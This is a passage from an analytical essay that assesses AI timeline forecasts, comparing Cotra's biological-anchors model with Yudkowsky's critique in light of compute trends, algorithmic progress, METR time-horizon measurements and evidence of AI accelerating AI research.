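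Yudkowsky wrote that the makers of human-level AI would take a different approach "that eats computing power in a different way". Reasoning models partly fit that description, since they use much more computation while they work and learn partly from their own attempts. But they are still Transformers, and developers still begin by training them to predict enormous amounts of text. I count them as a new stage of training, a smaller change than Yudkowsky predicted but a bigger one than Cotra's smooth halving allowed for. The lack of a bigger change by 2026 isn't strong evidence against Yudkowsky, because he allowed that AI might use familiar methods if it arrived as early as 2025, and his firmer prediction was about 2040.

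### The view that essential ideas are missing

Yudkowsky expects new ideas to bring human-level AI sooner than hardware forecasts suggest. Several prominent researchers also think the important ideas are missing, but conclude that human-level AI will take longer.

Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that an age of scaling was ending and the field was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalize far worse than people. They can do very well on hard tests and then make elementary mistakes in ordinary work. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

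Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks predicting text is the wrong foundation for human-level AI. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and taken in some 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that human-level AI will need to learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data, using a design that predicts the consequences of actions. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. By that definition, a system that has mastered a thousand tasks by practising each one millions of times may not be very intelligent.

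Together, these points make a serious argument. Developers can train a model to do almost anything for which they have enough examples or an automatic way to check answers. Much valuable work offers neither, and people can do it because they learn quickly from a little experience. If no amount of text or practice gives models that ability, then no amount of computation would be enough with present methods, whether 10^33 or 10^41 FLOP. The date of human-level AI would then depend on when somebody has the right idea, which a forecast of chip prices couldn't predict.

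The performance of systems in late 2026 counts against that argument. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A critic who thought that models could only recite what they had practised would not have expected them to carry out connected steps that would take a skilled person more than three working days.

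These are largely software tasks with checkable answers, which people who hold the missing-ideas view expect models to do well. METR also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has a comparable measure of how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar job. The evidence therefore counts heavily against the claim that progress will stop soon, but less against the claim that people learn in a way that models can't.

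A cruder method might also be enough. Kokotajlo argued that an oversupply of computing power can make up for a worse design, and an oversupply of data might do the same. A system that needs a million attempts to learn a job could still learn it if developers can simulate the job. One objection is that collecting records of every kind of work would take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers whether this would stop automated research from accelerating, and concludes that it would only slow it down.

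In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky doubted that a new paradigm could be confidently expected. He pointed out that deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade. If the field changed its methods more often before 2012, he thought this was probably because it was making less progress. Researchers have less reason to look for a new approach while the present one keeps working. This is an argument against both Yudkowsky's expectation that a new paradigm will arrive unexpectedly early and LeCun's view that one is necessary.

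### When computing power buys ideas

In the three-factor argument, what researchers know and what hardware they can afford are separate quantities. It is becoming harder to separate the ideas people supply from the computing power they buy, because developers now use AI to do AI research. If a company can run thousands of AI researchers on its chips, its hardware helps determine what researchers know.

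AI systems had already found some improvements to algorithms by mid-2026. Examples include results from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests variations of programs, and entries in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) cautioned in July that these contributions were hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report the successes.

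Evidence about everyday research is less direct. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone must have at least doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions.

In November METR published a more detailed study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the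 first estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

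Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, worked out what it implies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on both training computation and better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate:

required speed-up of algorithms = 2 + (growth from computation ÷ growth from algorithms)

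If computing power and algorithms had contributed equally before, algorithms would need to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If these matter equally and the computation doesn't grow any faster, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of Cotra's figure, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic employees had informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

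Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, questioned the assumption about experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he uses a model in which

speed of algorithmic progress = constant × labour^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45

With this formula, tripling the speed through labour alone takes about seven times as much labour. If computing power for experiments grows in proportion, three times as much of each is enough. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. If so, a good part of the acceleration credited to AI came from extra hardware for experiments, and AI's share falls from 80% to less than half.

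Researchers still disagree about how far a shortage of experiments can hold back research. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied four leading AI companies in 2025 and found that labour could readily replace computation in one version of their analysis, but not in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Peter Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading language models and estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. By his estimate, the other half needed more, and a count of innovations is a poor measure of their importance, since two inventions may explain most of the measured gain.

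The dependence on scale makes the problem worse. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention as valuable as the Transformer might look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small test. An automated researcher with a thousand ideas would therefore still need large training runs to find out which ones work at scale.

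*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as far as the available training computation allows. A sudden leap in algorithms would then bring little immediate benefit, and hardware would again limit progress. Progress through better data may escape this limit. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find better training text simply by trying one selection after another.

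In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new chips and no new human researchers. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip. If AI can do more tasks but isn't more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work. If it becomes more efficient but still can't do some tasks, the people who must do them slow the research. He therefore requires both to improve fast enough that each doubling of research effort produces more than enough improvement for the next doubling. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 is enough.

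The second figure is so close to the threshold that acceleration continued in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out shortages of computation for experiments and training, so the true chance could be lower. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. Researchers now have many graphs of the knowledge that Yudkowsky thought nobody could measure, but the graphs differ too much to settle whether computers can come up with the ideas by themselves.

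### Running old methods at modern scale

The most useful experiment would be to train models using the best methods of 2016 and the computing power of 2026. Epoch AI has called for larger tests of this general kind, as have Patel and Han. A thorough version would test every combination of old and new network designs with old and new training text, using computing power from 10^17 to at least 10^23 FLOP, and score the results on practical tasks as well as on predicting text.

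Training an LSTM to match GPT-2 would not be expensive by the industry's standards. If GPT-2 took about 10^21 FLOP and an LSTM needs 77 times as much, the training would take a little under 10^23 FLOP. At the 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that is less than $1 million. The real cost would be several times higher, because LSTMs run inefficiently on modern chips and finding good settings would take many trial runs.

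Those trial runs are essential to a fair result because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and almost nobody has done the same for large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues give a cautionary example involving optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. People long believed that an older optimizer was inherently bad at training Transformers, until a 2025 study found that with the right settings it did almost as well as the usual one.

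If the LSTM kept improving along its present curve, developers could have reached today's abilities without the Transformer by spending a few hundred times as much on computation. Cotra would then be right to count ideas as a saving in computation, though her rate was too slow. If the LSTM caught up with the Transformer once the team had tuned it properly, computing power would deserve more credit than anyone has given it since 2017. If it levelled off well below GPT-2 however much computation it got, Yudkowsky's position would gain most, because what the Transformer added could not be described as a saving in computation. A similar trial of 2006 Go programs would be cheaper still, but both sides would have to agree beforehand which ideas the programmers could use.

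## How both sides' predictions have fared since 2020

Both sides made predictions about the years leading up to human-level AI, so we can start scoring them now. Cotra's are easy to find, since most are inputs to her model. Yudkowsky's come from an essay, a bet and a few remarks online, and people still disagree about what some of them meant.

### Budgets for training

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, but the true figure was probably lower. One estimate puts the training of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at about $400 million, excluding experiments, on which developers spend far more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, so a model would have cost $1 billion if its training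 and experiments took 6% of that year's budget. Cotra's forecast, made when GPT-3's training had cost only a few million dollars, was right to within a factor of about three.

Other forecasters did far worse. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. The cost of training GPT-4.5 passed their figure for 2050 about 25 years early. The superforecasters also expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, while Cotra had assumed 2.5 years.

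Cotra also predicted that larger training runs would keep producing better AI. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Alexander says he had found this idea deeply unintuitive, but it has held up. Most of the improvement since 2020 has come from giant data centres, and researchers have been able to express better algorithms as a multiple of computation, as her model required.

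### What went wrong with 2050

Alexander blames the late date mainly on one input. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Davidson's version of the model with measurements by Epoch AI. Many of Crox's criticisms apply to Cotra's version too.

| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
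| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error in Cotra's forecast. Her main source had measured progress on an image-recognition benchmark that was already easy by 2019, and she assumed an even slower rate than the one measured there. Alexander says later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is still plenty of room for improvement.

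Alexander thinks that correcting this one input would have brought her forecast very close to current ones, but that is true only if the correction also removes her limits on how much algorithms can improve in total. In the simplified calculation for a 10^33 FLOP training run, her assumptions gave 2040. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the calculation gives 2038 with her medium-horizon limit of a thousandfold total improvement, and 2030 with no limit. At that rate, algorithms would have reached her short-horizon limit of a hundredfold by about 2024.

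The measured rate is doubtful because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved 2.1-fold a year at the scale of large models. With that rate, the same calculation without a limit gives 2033.

Alexander also says that Davidson's model, which forecasts when AI will be able to automate the whole economy, gives 2030 once it uses the measured growth rates. But Crox made two changes to the model.

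| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower computing requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox averaged several scenarios, some with slower growth later, and settled on about 2030. The faster growth rates explain only about half of the shift. The other half comes from his cutting the compute requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then used Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute they would need to automate the rest.

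So the lower requirement comes from the performance of existing AI systems and a guess about how it will grow, not from estimates of the computation in a human brain or over a childhood. The 2030 date supports Cotra's general approach of comparing a requirement with growing effective compute, but it is much weaker support for using biology to find the requirement.

### Yudkowsky's predictions about methods

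Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized GPT-3 would level off not far above GPT-3's abilities. Nobody has trained such a model, which by Cotra's estimate would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. But OpenAI's GPT-4, which predated reasoning models, was far more capable than GPT-3 and took only about seventy times as much computation to train. It would be strange if a much larger network of the same general kind stopped improving before it reached GPT-4's level.

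His suspicion was wrong about most of what people use language models for, but close to right about one kind of unfamiliar problem. On Chollet's ARC puzzles, ordinary language models barely improved, and scores rose quickly only after developers changed the training method.

He was also too pessimistic about mixture-of-experts, which he named as a way to use less computing power but doubted would work well. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek's improvements to it among the techniques behind a Chinese model that matched OpenAI's o1, presumably at a fraction of the development cost. This mistake hardly hurts his case, since he had argued that researchers would find less compute-intensive alternatives to training one huge network, and they adopted the one he had named. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts only about doubles efficiency, a gain that could easily fit within Cotra's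 smooth trend.

His larger prediction, that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant, hasn't come true so far. Reasoning models were a smaller change than he described, though his firmer forecast runs until about 2040.

One prediction allows a direct comparison between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who was close to Open Philanthropy and had advised Cotra. Both gave a probability that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said 16% and Christiano said 8%. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, Yudkowsky scores one bit more than Christiano. He also scores higher than the superforecasters, who seem to have given it at least 5%, though all of them thought the result unlikely.

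### Yudkowsky's dates

In 2017 Yudkowsky made a half-serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid $100 up front because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended. If the world survives, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

The bet shows that he took an early date seriously, but it isn't good evidence of his median date. People often read it as a forecast with even odds, but its terms are also those of a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone might accept while thinking that AI would probably not end the world by 2030.

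In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he guessed that scaling it up would not be enough for human-level AI and that getting there would take surprisingly long. He added that parents conceiving then might have "a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". Such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028. If the remark implies a median forecast, it is around that date, but the remark was a dark joke and so is weak evidence of what he would actually forecast.

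His clearest claim about dates was that 2050 was too late. Most of the forecasters Alexander follows now agree, and so does Cotra. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she wrote that her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative only weeks after she had made them. In a November 2026 post, after METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, she said a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded.

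Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also brought their forecasts forward because of METR's study. All of them now think an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These forecasts can't yet prove Yudkowsky right about 2050, but they leave few informed people defending Cotra's original date.

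### Current systems on the anchor scale

Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI stopped publishing the size of its training runs, so placing current systems on Cotra's scale takes some guesswork. Estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at more than 10^26. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, so training compute doesn't rise with every release. If the largest runs have grown between 3.6-fold and fivefold a year since GPT-4.5, those of late 2026 use ten to twenty times as much compute as GPT-4.5 did, or roughly 10^27 FLOP.

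Cotra based her requirements on the algorithms of 2020, so this figure has to include six years of algorithmic progress. The table uses four rates for that progress.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute in late 2026 (FLOP) | Position on Cotra's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's forecast) | 5 × 10^27 | Just below her adjusted lifetime median |
| 1.6-fold (Patel and Han) | 2 × 10^28 | Just above her adjusted lifetime median |
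| 3-fold (the rate Crox used) | 7 × 10^29 | Just below the usual short-horizon figure |
| 10-fold (an Epoch AI researcher's guess) | 10^33 | At the usual figures for the genome and medium horizon |

The rows differ by more than five orders of magnitude, almost entirely because nobody knows how much algorithms have improved. Every row is far above 10^24, the raw computation of a human childhood, which GPT-4 had already passed with physical computation alone. Cotra never thought 10^24 would be enough, but her higher lifetime figure of 10^28 is now in doubt too, because unless algorithms have improved as slowly as she expected, developers have trained models with that much effective compute without producing transformative AI.

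On the highest estimate, developers have also passed the short-horizon requirement, even at Cotra's median of 10^31. On the middle estimate of threefold progress, they would reach that median in a little over a year if growth continued at the measured 10.7-fold rate.

The larger anchors can't fail in this way yet. If transformative AI arrives well before effective compute reaches 10^36, the long-horizon and evolution figures will have been higher than necessary but still correct as upper bounds. An anchor can be confirmed only if transformative AI arrives at about the compute it specifies, and even then a different anchor might have been close by luck.

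### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure more directly what these systems can do. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the longest horizons will reach a working month (about 170 hours) in the autumn of 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) about a year later.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses these measurements to test Cotra's anchors. AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so he considers the short-horizon anchor "ruled out". He also doubts that AI will need a horizon of years, since companies can divide most projects into shorter tasks.

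METR and Cotra use "horizon" to mean different things. METR's horizon is the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's is how long a model waits for useful feedback during training. A model could learn from feedback every few seconds and end up able to work for days. If that is what happened, METR's results support the short-horizon anchor, because they show how much a model can learn from frequent feedback. But developers also train reasoning models on whole tasks, where feedback comes only at the end, so the results don't clearly favour either the short or the medium horizon. They do make it less likely that a model has to wait a year for feedback during training.

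The trend in METR's time horizons seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

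Doubling the time horizon may also take more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons was easier than it looked, but this doesn't explain the recent growth beyond an hour.

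A more serious doubt is whether progress on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about a year and a half behind. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly, so the gap is widening.

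METR found a similar weakness when it tested judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results are the main reason to think no anchor has been confirmed yet. The best systems can do several days' work on some problems, but they still can't reliably replace people in deciding what to work on.

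### The argument of December 2025

In the December 2025 discussion about Open Philanthropy's grants, Yudkowsky said his 2021 essay stood out as "clearly correct in retrospect" and had shown that Cotra's analysis was wrong when she made it. He thought the essay had roughly no effect on the foundation.

One participant replied that Cotra's dates had not obviously aged worse than Yudkowsky's. The participant guessed that her 2050 median for transformative AI implied about 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy alone. The bet with Caplan and the kindergarten remark suggested that Yudkowsky expected such an AI around 2028 to 2030. If it arrives in 2035, Cotra's date will be 21 years too late and Yudkowsky's five to seven years too early. Her date will be closer than his only if it arrives after about 2042 or 2043.

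Yudkowsky repeated that neither he nor Cotra knew the date, and said this was better than giving a lot of wrong reasons for one. The participant didn't accept that Yudkowsky had stayed neutral, since he had publicly attacked the 2050 forecast but not the very early ones. Yudkowsky said he had disliked the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, because it sacrificed credibility. He said he hadn't expected complaining to help. Kokotajlo replied that his team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had asked.

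Yudkowsky can't take full credit for a better forecast, because he gave no probabilities that could have scored badly. He was still entitled to criticize a calculation without offering a date of his own.

Others defended Open Philanthropy by pointing to the superforecasters, who had been badly wrong about training budgets. Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters had learned what the foundation wanted to hear. He noted that when it ran a contest for criticism of its views, the prizes went to people who argued for later dates and lower risk. A defender answered that superforecasters who wanted to please the foundation would have given higher figures, closer to Cotra's, and that the simpler explanation was that nearly everyone had underestimated AI. This fits the budget forecasts better, though it doesn't show that the foundation judged the contest well.

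The foundation had also produced an earlier date before ChatGPT made such dates popular. Davidson's model moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. Someone who had worked on the model said that its basic structure and argument existed by December 2021.

Another participant pointed out that Cotra had forecast transformative AI by a strict definition. The software must be able to raise the world economy's growth rate about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people use it wherever that would be profitable. An AI that can do all of a researcher's work might not have that effect until someone has built enough robots and factories, so human-level AI in 2030 would not automatically refute a median forecast near 2050.

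That defence is reasonable for the definition, but the gap would have to be large. Slow adoption doesn't count towards it, because the definition assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable. Twenty years is also a long time for human-level AI to work on robots and factories.

### The date and the method

A correct date doesn't prove that the argument for it was good, and a wrong one may come from a single bad input to a sound method. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for reasoning that AI could arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded sooner than Cotra expected or because researchers invented something better in the meantime. To illustrate with invented numbers, if deep learning has a 40% chance of succeeding by 2050, and a replacement has a 50% chance if it doesn't, the total chance is 70%.

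Alexander thinks deep learning is turning out to be the way to reach human-level AI. If so, Yudkowsky will have been right about the date and right that AI could arrive by more than one method, though it will have come by the one he doubted. Cotra will have been right about the method but wrong about how fast people would make progress with it.

One critic of Alexander's review thought this was still too generous to Cotra, because multiplying rough guesses works only when each guess is roughly right. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But if nobody understands one of the quantities, its error can be any size, and careful work on the other four won't help. The critic describes the danger well, but algorithmic progress was not a quantity that nobody understood. Cotra named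 it as her least-researched input, and later measurements improved on her estimate.

Another critic suspected that social pressure had determined an acceptable date beforehand, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another input to keep that date. Alexander replied that she had little choice about the rate, because only one study had measured what she needed. Even if she had rounded its result in the other direction, her date would still have been too late.

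The critic pointed to her 2022 revision, in which she moved her median ten years earlier. She made about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, and attributed most of them to further thought and conversation rather than to events. In 2020, reasonable versions of the same model could therefore have given an earlier date, even with the wrong figure for algorithms. This makes it harder to blame the whole error on a single bad measurement, though it doesn't show that anyone chose 2050 in advance.
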